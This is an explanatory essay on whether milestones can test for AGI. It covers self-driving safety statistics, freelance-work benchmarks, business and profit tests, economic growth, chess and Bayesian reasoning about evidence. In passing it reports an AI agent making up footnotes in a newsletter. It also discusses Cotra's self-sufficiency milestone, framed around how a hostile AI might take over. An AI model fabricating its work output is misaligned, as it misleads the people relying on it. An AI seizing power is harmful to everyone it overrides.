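Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3 / *n* equal to that rate gives *n* ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo passed 275 million miles in the summer of 2026, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit him. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the required distance rises to about 578 million miles.

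Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault. The test is also harsh, because the national rate counts each death once even when several vehicles were involved, and it covers rural roads and freeways as well as city streets. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its much stronger result for serious injuries is possible because those crashes are more common.

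Measuring the death rate precisely would take far longer. Random variation in a count is about the square root of the count, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June, and at that pace it would need more than 40 years. By then its software would have changed many times, so the early miles would not measure the safety of the current version.

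By the same formula, one million miles without a death would show only that Tesla's death rate was below 300 per 100 million miles, which is about 275 times the human rate.

### Why these miles don't test Level 5

The formula applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove, so extra miles in Phoenix can't show how safe they are in snow. Suppose a fleet has 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles in dry cities but would have 10 in snow. If it drives only in dry cities, it looks more than five times as safe as people. If 10% of all driving were in snow and the fleet drove the same proportion of its miles there, its overall rate would be 1.18, slightly worse than the human rate.

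Companies also choose when not to drive. When Waymo suspends its service for a storm, it records no miles and no crashes, so the storm doesn't affect its safety figures. At Level 5, the suspension would count as a failure if ordinary drivers were still managing to drive.

A random sample of ordinary drivers' journeys would be a better test, with every refusal, unsafe act and unnecessary call for help counted as a failure. By the same formula, a car that completed 1,000 such journeys without a failure would probably fail on fewer than 0.3% of all such journeys, or fewer than three a year for a family that makes 1,000. This test would be much cheaper than driving hundreds of millions of miles, but it couldn't establish the death rate, so a convincing case for Level 5 would need both.

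### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often been wrong about self-driving cars, though not always in the same direction.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, 2015 | His 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Wrong |
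| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up points in a major US city before 2032 | Arguably wrong by eight years |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong |
| Urmson, by 2019 | Small deployments within five years, then a spread over 30 to 50 years | First part right, second part still open |
| Musk, 2020 | The basic functions for Level 5 complete by the end of the year | Wrong |
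| Musk, 2025 | Tesla robotaxis available to about half the US population by the end of the year | Wrong |

Musk was right that Tesla would eventually carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but badly wrong about when. He was also too confident about the hardware. In 2019 he said new Teslas had everything they needed for full self-driving except better software. According to AIAIAI.FYI, he has since said that the chip in about 4 million cars has a fault that cuts its memory bandwidth to one-eighth of its successor's.

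Urmson's predictions were more accurate after he separated the first deployments from the spread of the technology. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, within the five years he predicted for the first deployments. Nobody can check his prediction of 30 to 50 years for the spread until at least 2049. A fleet of 4,488 cars in a country with more than 250 million vehicles is consistent with either a slow spread or the start of a fast one.

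Brooks published his list on 1 January 2018 and reviews it every New Year. He was right to doubt the companies' promises and was much closer than Musk on Level 5. But he underestimated Level 4. Since 2024, people in San Francisco have been able to order a Waymo from almost anywhere in its service area, which he didn't expect before 2032. His best defence is that a service isn't fully driverless if its cars get human advice every 206 miles.

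### What to expect by 2030

Forecasts for 2030 mostly concern the number of Level 4 taxis. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that the United States would have about 35,000 robotaxis by 2030. Waymo already has about an eighth of that number. It could reach the full number by adding cars and cities, even if its cars were never able to drive in a snowstorm.

Level 5 looks unlikely by the end of 2030, with perhaps a 10% chance. If Waymo halved its need for remote help every year, after four years its cars would still stop for help about once every 3,300 miles, or four times a year for an average driver. They would also have to master freeways, snow and unmapped country roads. The chance is not lower mainly because general AI models are improving very quickly, and a car that could use one fast enough might cope with closed lanes and police signals without special training.

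In 2022 the programmer John Carmack bet fellow programmer Jeff Atwood $10,000 that Level 5 cars would be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Atwood is ahead, but the two could disagree about who won if Waymo serves every large American city by the deadline. The bet requires the cars to be available only in major cities, but a taxi that works only there isn't Level 5, however well it drives.

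## Can jobs, profits or economic growth serve as the test?

No economic measure works as a test of AGI by itself. The most informative ones measure how often AI systems do real paid work well enough for a client to accept it. On one set of freelance projects, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of them in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. Employment, profits and growth are weaker tests because they also depend on things like competition, population and construction. Microsoft's chief executive has proposed growth of 10% a year as the real benchmark, but there is no sign of growth that fast.

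### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". A machine passes by doing the jobs people are paid to do, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that this was far too difficult, and replied "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*.

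For Nilsson, the test was whether machines could do a job, not whether employers had automated it, partly because many jobs would disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips had. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested in *What is AGI?* (2013) giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It admitted that probably no single person could pass a long list of these exams, but thought that an AI with a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train itself for all of them.

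A machine's score depends on which jobs are on the list and how much each one counts. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) gives a sample of 22 jobs, including computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. About eight of the 22 are mainly physical, so a system that could do all the others would score about 64% even if it couldn't handle objects. Weighting each job by its number of workers would change the score, because the United States has millions of retail salespeople and fewer than 2,000 geographers.

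### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to Nilsson's test for work done on a computer. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it by recruiting 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and paying them an average of $41 for each sample of their past work. After checking these samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they kept 240 projects. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

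Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

An AI agent receives the brief and files, works alone and hands in its result. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that evaluators agree about 94% of the time. 230 of the projects are private so that developers can't train their models on them.

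The best score barely changed for several months, then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported the July result. The November result comes from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with others, which Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% in that comparison.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
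|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The score doubled about every three months on average. It can't keep doubling for long, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

Some of the increase came from a better set-up. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Better models also contributed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the set-up, and in July Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8, though with a larger budget.

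An AI can complete a project without doing it profitably. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each attempt. If every attempt cost that much and 15.8% succeeded, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the professionals charged on average. At a 41.3% success rate, each would cost about $363. Neither figure includes the time a client would spend finding and rejecting the failures.

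Rejecting flawed projects takes skill. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators.

The 41.3% also overstates the share of the money AI could earn if it succeeds mainly on small jobs. Suppose an agent completed only the cheaper half of the projects. Each cost $200 or less, so together they would be worth at most $24,000 of the total of about $144,000. The automation rate would be 50%, but the agent would earn no more than 17% of the money.

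The index also doesn't represent all remote work. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that requires talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take months to appear. If a freelancer spends half her week finding out what her clients want, the index would test only the other half of her job.

### Office tasks and whole jobs

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark at first gave a very different picture of AI's abilities. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours. One task is to prepare a price quotation for a customer of a medical equipment company, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. Other experts compare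 the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was then 4%. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are mostly design, video and other visual work. The claim that AI could do most economically valuable work would therefore have been roughly right for GDPval's tasks but completely wrong for the freelance projects.

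Both benchmarks state the task clearly and provide what the worker needs. In an office, an employee often has to find out what the boss meant, which spreadsheet is current and whether a colleague has already done the work. Brand and Burnham therefore think even very high scores would change jobs without eliminating them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time delegating to AI and checking its output, as programmers already do.

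Epoch AI has tested AI agents on its own staff's work. In February, a researcher there gave agents three of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). One agent copied an article into the group's newsletter software but made up the footnotes. Hong, Burnham and Bye later assembled a larger collection of such tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with average scores of 65%. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

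These results are more consistent than they might seem. An agent that gets two-thirds of every assignment right may not complete any of them, and a manager who has to find the mistakes in the rest might prefer to do the work herself. However, Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, whose staff may be harder to satisfy than most clients.

Tests based on whole jobs also have the problem that Steve Newman called "self-polluting", since AI can change the job being used as the test. Epoch's staff used to prepare for podcasts by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the researcher expects the hard part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups during the recording.

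### What employment figures can show

Actual employment is a poor substitute for these tests. Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that US employers cut 6,000 jobs overall in November 2026, but the unemployment rate fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025. He regards the small loss as ordinary monthly noise. Job growth depends partly on population growth, so a weak figure doesn't necessarily mean that machines are replacing people.

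AI's effects may be easier to see in hiring than in unemployment, because a company that stops recruiting graduates can shrink for years without dismissing anyone. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. But this shortfall is measured against a forecast, and if companies hired too many office workers in 2021, some of it would have happened without AI.

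In an international survey summarised by Orrell (2026) in *The Daily Scrape*, 78% of firms said they used AI, but their executives estimated that its net effect on employment over the past three years was close to zero. An average of zero can hide large changes in both directions, for example if one firm replaces 50 translators and another hires 50 electricians.

High employment wouldn't rule out AGI either. The Foresight Institute points to the principle of comparative advantage, which implies that people can gain from trading with machines that are better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or answer 200 calls in an hour, and a person can write one report or answer ten calls. The AI could write 100 reports in each hour it spends on calls, so it makes sense to leave some calls to the person. But the principle doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If running another copy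 of the AI costs only a few cents an hour, nobody will pay the person much for ten calls.

### Can AI run a business?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed a business test in 2023. An AI would be given $100,000 and asked to turn it into $1 million within a few months by selling goods on an online retail platform. It would have to find a promising product, get it designed, negotiate with a manufacturer, and handle marketing and delivery, with people stepping in only where necessary. Suleyman wanted to measure what AI can do in the world rather than what it can say. He described passing the test as a sign of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he expects to come before AGI.

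A single success could easily be luck. A program could stake the whole $100,000 on a fair bet with a 10% chance of returning $1 million. If 20 teams did this, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. A seller can gamble similarly by spending everything on one fashionable toy. A convincing result would require many attempts, with every failure published, and a comparison with human sellers who started with the same money.

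Jensen Huang's test, an AI that builds a company worth $1 billion, also has the problem that a company's value is partly an opinion. An investor who pays $10 million for 1% of a start-up has valued it at $1 billion, whatever it earns. No AI has publicly passed even this test. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the technology analyst Gil Luria says the idea remains hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a business.

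A billion-dollar company built by one person with AI would be a remarkable achievement, but one run by AI with no people at all would be much better evidence of AGI. The one person might have supplied the idea, the contacts and most of the judgement. Her company could also have only one employee on paper while paying hundreds of contractors. And very small firms were already worth that much well before current AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012.

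Small shops have provided more evidence than billion-dollar companies. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude let staff talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes at a loss, and didn't accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. Newer models did better in a second phase, but staff could still talk them into bad deals. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that running a profitable vending machine was one of the useful things Claude Opus 4.5 still couldn't do.

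Andon Labs has since put an AI agent in charge of an ordinary shop in San Francisco. The shop reportedly lost about $62,000 in four months. The loss is only moderate evidence about the AI's ability, because rent and wages in San Francisco are high and many new shops lose money at first. A fair trial would compare the shop with similar ones that people opened at the same time with the same budget.

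Running a shop tests things that the freelance projects leave out. The agent has to deal with the consequences of its own decisions for months, and some customers try to exploit it. Andrew Ng's proposed test of several days' remote work would cover some of this, but a shop lasts longer and testers don't have to invent the difficulties.

### The $100 billion clause

Under their early agreements, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, so the two companies needed a way to decide when OpenAI had built it. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have AGI once it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists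 this threshold among the definitions based on economic effects rather than abilities.

The threshold made sense in a contract, because lawyers can argue about profits more productively than about intelligence, and it protected Microsoft from losing its rights before the investors had made their money. It makes much less sense as a test of AGI. Nvidia had $96 billion in revenue in one recent quarter, according to Roytburg. At that pace, with a 30% profit margin, it would earn $115 billion in profit over a year, but selling chips doesn't make Nvidia's software generally intelligent.

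AGI might also earn very little for the company that built it. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could make their industry like ride-hailing, where Uber and Lyft earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. If several companies had AGI and kept undercutting one another on price, most of the benefit would go to their customers. OpenAI was still losing money in 2026.

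OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025, announcing in a joint statement that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, while Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. The panel dealt with a conflict of interest, because OpenAI could otherwise have saved a great deal of money by declaring AGI early. But the companies didn't explain what evidence the experts would need. The old threshold measured the wrong thing, but it was clear, and the experts who replaced it would have to use their own judgement because no new threshold was published.

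A new agreement in April 2026 removed the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" five months later, the announcement did not change what OpenAI owed. The agreement removed one financial reason for OpenAI to exaggerate its progress, but it also removed a reason for anyone to check whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

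### Growth of 10% a year

In a podcast interview in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called companies' claims to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. He reasoned that if AI is as important as the industrial revolution, its effect should appear in economic growth. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in just over seven years, compared with 23 years at 3%, which is close to the world's recent rate.

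The American economy is growing well but not at that speed. The government's revised estimate is that output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% over the three months. Output per hour worked is a better measure of what technology contributes, because an economy can also grow by employing more people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, about the average since the Second World War.

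AI's share of that is probably small. Executives in the survey Orrell summarises estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. Raising world growth from 3% to 10% would take seven points, more than ten times what they expected. Orrell also cites the economist Torsten Slok, who found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500.

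Part of the recent growth comes from building data centres rather than from using AI. GDP includes a new data centre when a company builds it, even if the computers inside never do anything useful. Halperin puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at around 2% of GDP a year. If this spending rose from 1% to 2% of GDP in one year, it would directly add about one percentage point to growth. If half the money went on imported chips, it would add only half a point, because GDP excludes imports. If the companies spent the same amount the following year, it would add nothing directly to growth, although the data centres might by then be doing far more useful work.

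GDP can also leave out the benefits of using AI. If a tenant asks a chatbot to check her lease instead of paying a lawyer $300, she is better off, but measured output may fall. Economies can also grow quickly without AI. China grew at about 10% a year for roughly three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had, and American output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in one quarter of 2020 as businesses reopened after the first pandemic closures. Only several years of 10% growth across the whole world would be strong evidence of something new, and by then the change would be obvious without a test.

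Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) because they reflect what investors expect as well as what has already happened. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates. Investors who expected growth of 10% should therefore demand real rates near 10%.

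Real rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres. But they are still nowhere near 10%. In a study he cites, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields on US government bonds have fallen by more than a tenth of a point, on average, around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests that the releases disappointed investors. Interest rates are a useful but limited signal, because government borrowing and central banks also move them and investors can be wrong about AI.

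### An AI population that needs no people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population, which no accounting rule or burst of construction could satisfy. The population includes AI systems, the chips they run on, their power supply, robots, and the factories that make all of these. The test is whether the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

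The AIs would first have to keep the power on. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the data centres, and replace whatever wore out. The AIs might initially multiply on their existing hardware by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more chips. That would mean mining very pure quartz, making silicon wafers from it, etching circuits with lithography machines, and building new data centres and power sources.

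The AIs would fail the test if there were a single gap in this chain. If robots could make everything except one lubricant for the lithography machines, the AI population would last only until its stores of the lubricant and its spare machines ran out. In the long run, the AIs would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their factories and protect themselves against solar storms. Cotra thinks this would take new science, eventually far beyond what people know now.

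The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI might be able to run a power station while people still did the work, and it would then fail if the people died. Cotra considers this an advantage, since she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own production as soon as they can. She also chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. A hostile AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, though she notes it might seize power earlier while still relying on people for physical work.

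As a test of AGI, it is much too strict. An AI could match skilled people at every cognitive task and still need a human engineer to repair its cooling system. The test is also impossible to run in full. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still help, and nobody is sure whether the system could do without them. Companies could reduce the doubt by testing one part at a time. They might keep people out of a power station for a year, then do the same with a chip factory and its suppliers, and record each time somebody had to go in.

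Cotra wrote that AI clearly lacked the necessary abilities at the start of 2026. She thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

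## Can AI meet a milestone without being generally intelligent?

Yes, because any single task may have a solution that doesn't require general intelligence. In 1997 a computer that could only play chess beat the world champion. A milestone is therefore stronger evidence of AGI if one system has to do many different things that its developers couldn't prepare it for. Level 5 self-driving would be moderate evidence of AGI, a transformed game industry would be weak evidence, and an internet written mostly by AI would be almost no evidence.

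### Chess and Racter's book

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He foresaw that, because people generally believed chess required thinking, a good chess program would force them either to accept that machines could think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", as Ensmenger recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). In 1973 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and William Chase wrote that anyone who devised such a program would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

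The programs that succeeded used a method called minimax, which works in three steps:

1. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on for several moves.
2. It scores each position at the end of these lines using rules of thumb, such as the value of the pieces left on the board.
3. It works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

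Suppose one move could lead to a score of +5 or −3, depending on the opponent's reply, and another could lead to +1 or +2. The program plays the second move, because a good opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −3.

No computer can search a whole game this way. Ensmenger gives averages of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns per game, which implies a 133-digit number of possible games. Deep Blue searched an average of six to eight moves ahead, but it examined 200 million positions a second, which was enough to beat Garry Kasparov.

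Deep Blue could only play chess, so it wasn't generally intelligent, whether or not its search counted as thinking. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought, but now saw that a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied to such critics in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. He called the machine "a little bit" intelligent, with tremendous knowledge of an incredibly narrow area.

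Racter's book was a different kind of false positive, because the program wasn't good at its one task. Warner Books sold Racter's *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984) as "Computer Prose and Poetry by Racter", and a typical sentence reads "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow." The magazine *Omni* had bought the program's first short story in January 1980, before Racter had written it, so the editors can't have been judging its quality. If a milestone had required only publication, the novelty of the author would have counted as literary ability. Requiring readers to choose the book without knowing who wrote it could have excluded Racter, but no stricter rule about chess would have excluded Deep Blue, because it played better than anyone else.

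### Requiring many unlike tasks

The obvious remedy is to require one system to do many different things. If each of five tasks has an independent 50% chance of having a narrow solution that somebody can find, the chance that all five have one is about 3%. Even if they all did, a single system would have to contain all five solutions.

This argument is weak because it assumes the tests are independent. A student has to study separately for law, medical and history exams, but a language model that has absorbed most of what people have written about all three subjects can rely on recall in every exam. Twenty written exams may therefore be little better than one as a test of generality, while adding a task in an unfamiliar kitchen would make the set much harder to pass by recall.

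Two tasks are separate in the relevant sense if a shortcut to one doesn't help with the other. This is hard to verify from scores alone. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies which found that AI systems' abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. This may be because larger models have more general ability, which helps with everything, or because they have absorbed more material related to every test. If the second explanation is right, scores should fall when the questions are unlike anything in the training data.

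The five tasks Gary Marcus proposed to Elon Musk involve subjects as varied as novels, kitchens and mathematical proofs. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who set out DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" in *Position*, doubted that passing them would be sufficient. They thought failing some of the tasks might show that a system wasn't AGI, but that the set would need more work to be comprehensive. Developers can see from any published list of tasks, however long, exactly which narrow solutions they need.

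### Does a bundle of specialised models count?

Suppose a company combines ten specialised programs, including a chess engine, a driving network and a translation model, and adds software that sends each request to the right one. To a user, this is a single system that can do ten different tasks. It also fits an old complaint, quoted in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI research had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

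A rule against all bundles would exclude too much. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that evaluators should judge a whole system, including its built-in tools and modules. They point out that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, that the parts may be impossible to separate, and that the human brain has specialised modules too. They admit it is odd that, by this standard, a model becomes more intelligent whenever someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, questions about historical events no longer test its memory. The researchers therefore want the people it is compared with to have the same tools.

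Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may use a very large context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) to reread a company's entire codebase every morning and appear to remember it. This is expensive, and the researchers expect it to fail on work that builds up weeks of context. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is partly about whether such help should count, because GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on software that preserved its reasoning.

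A practical way to test for general intelligence is to set tasks that nobody had in mind when building the system. Suppose a bundle of specialized programs can do 60% of all the tasks a judge might choose. If its developers know the ten test tasks in advance, they can make sure the 60% includes all ten. If the judge draws ten at random after the developers have finished, the bundle has only about a 0.6% chance of passing them all.

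Under this rule, it doesn't matter how many parts a system has. A system made of ten specialists fails when the judge asks for an eleventh skill. But a system that wrote its own chess engine when asked to play chess would deserve credit, because it would have produced the specialist itself. Andrew Ng's proposed test comes close to this rule because the judge doesn't reveal the job in advance. The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage is further from it, because it forbids ten separate systems but names all ten tasks.

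### How much should a milestone change our minds?

Bayes' rule gives a precise meaning to the claim that a milestone is a "meaningful indicator" of AGI. It is simplest in terms of odds. A 20% chance that AGI exists means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. When a milestone occurs, the new odds are

odds before × (chance of the milestone with AGI / chance of the milestone without AGI).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

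Suppose the probability that AGI exists by a certain date is 20%, and the chance of seeing a milestone by then is 90% if AGI exists and 60% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so seeing the milestone raises the odds of AGI from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability from 20% to 27%. If the chance of seeing the milestone without AGI were only 5%, the ratio would be 18, and seeing it would raise the odds to 4.5 and the probability to 82%.

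The same calculation can be done with 100 imaginary worlds, 20 of which have AGI. The milestone occurs in 18 of those 20. If it also occurs in 48 of the other 80, 18 of the 66 worlds with the milestone have AGI. If it occurs in only 4 of the other 80, 18 of the 22 worlds with the milestone have AGI.

A milestone that AGI would almost certainly meet can therefore be nearly useless as evidence, because its value as evidence depends mostly on how hard it would be to meet without AGI. The figures in the next table are illustrative guesses, and all start from a 20% chance that AGI exists.

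| Milestone, by some fixed date | Chance with AGI | Chance without AGI | Likelihood ratio | Chance of AGI after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the text on the web | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| AI halves the number of people needed to make a typical big-budget game | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
| A company demonstrates a Level 5 car | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| AI makes a good ten-hour game from one paragraph | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |

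Existing models already write about half of new English articles, and cheap publishing could push AI's share of the web past 50%. This milestone therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that reaching it would be almost no evidence about whether AGI exists.

A transformed game industry is only slightly better evidence. Separate tools for art, voices, translation and code could make teams much smaller while people still designed the game and decided whether it was fun. If "transformed" means only that AI has changed the number of new games, the ratio would be close to 1, since that has already happened. The capability version in the last row is much stronger evidence, because one system would have to handle a long game's design, story and balance and keep them consistent.

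For Level 5, the first number is fairly low because companies may have little reason to build such a car even if AGI exists. The second, 15%, is low because a car that can drive anywhere must cope with many rare situations, and years of specialised work haven't yet produced one that can. People who argue about whether driving is AI-complete are arguing about this second number. Someone convinced that only general intelligence could handle those situations might put it at 3%, and a Level 5 car would then raise her estimate of the probability that AGI exists to 83%. Someone who expected enough driving data to solve the problem might put it at 40%, and the car would raise her estimate only to 27%.

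"Without AGI" could mean with anything from today's technology to a system just short of AGI. A Level 5 car might be weak evidence that AGI had arrived but still be good evidence that it was close.

### Training for the test

These probabilities can change once a milestone becomes famous, because developers start working towards it. Ensmenger notes that chess, for example, had numerical ratings, regular tournaments and, from 1980, a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Minimax programs also got stronger with every new generation of hardware, so their developers could show steady progress when much of AI research could not.

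Simon and his colleague Allen Newell originally wanted a chess program to make good moves for the right reasons, because they hoped to learn how people think. Winning later became the goal. IBM spent millions of dollars on Deep Blue and dismantled it after its six games against Kasparov. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had devoted themselves to racing the fruit flies they use in experiments. There would have been some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

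Modern benchmarks create the same incentives. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had answered about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems can take professional mathematicians hours. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its data while developing the model. This makes the score harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The article also reports a concern that models with enough computing power could pass the original ARC-AGI puzzles by generating possible answers and picking the best fit. This is similar to how Deep Blue played chess. In its most expensive setting, running o3 on a single puzzle cost about $3,000.

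Practising on problems similar to those in a test can give a system a real skill without making it more general. A learner driver who practises on hundreds of streets outside the examiner's route has learned to drive, but passing the test is no evidence that she can cook. Seeing the answers in advance may not produce even the one skill, since a learner who memorises the examiner's route may be lost in the next street.

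Evaluators can guard against memorised answers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones. They treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for mastering the task behind it. Burnell and colleagues call for private questions, outside auditors and testing each ability in several formats. Neither approach prevents a company from training heavily on the ability itself.

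If training of this kind raised the chance of meeting a milestone without AGI from 5% to 60%, the milestone would lose most of its value as evidence. Meeting it would raise the probability of AGI from 20% to 27% instead of 82%, even if the test and the score were the same. A surprising result on a test that nobody had aimed at is therefore better evidence than the same result after a long effort to pass the test.

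Targeting a milestone doesn't guarantee reaching it, however. Companies have worked on self-driving for well over a decade and still have no Level 5 car, whereas chess programs needed only faster search. Roads are also harder to memorise than a question set. But developers can choose the easiest version of a milestone, such as making a visual novel for a game test or driving in a city without snow for a driving test. AI could write most of the web without AI developers targeting that milestone, since publishers already use AI to produce text to make money.

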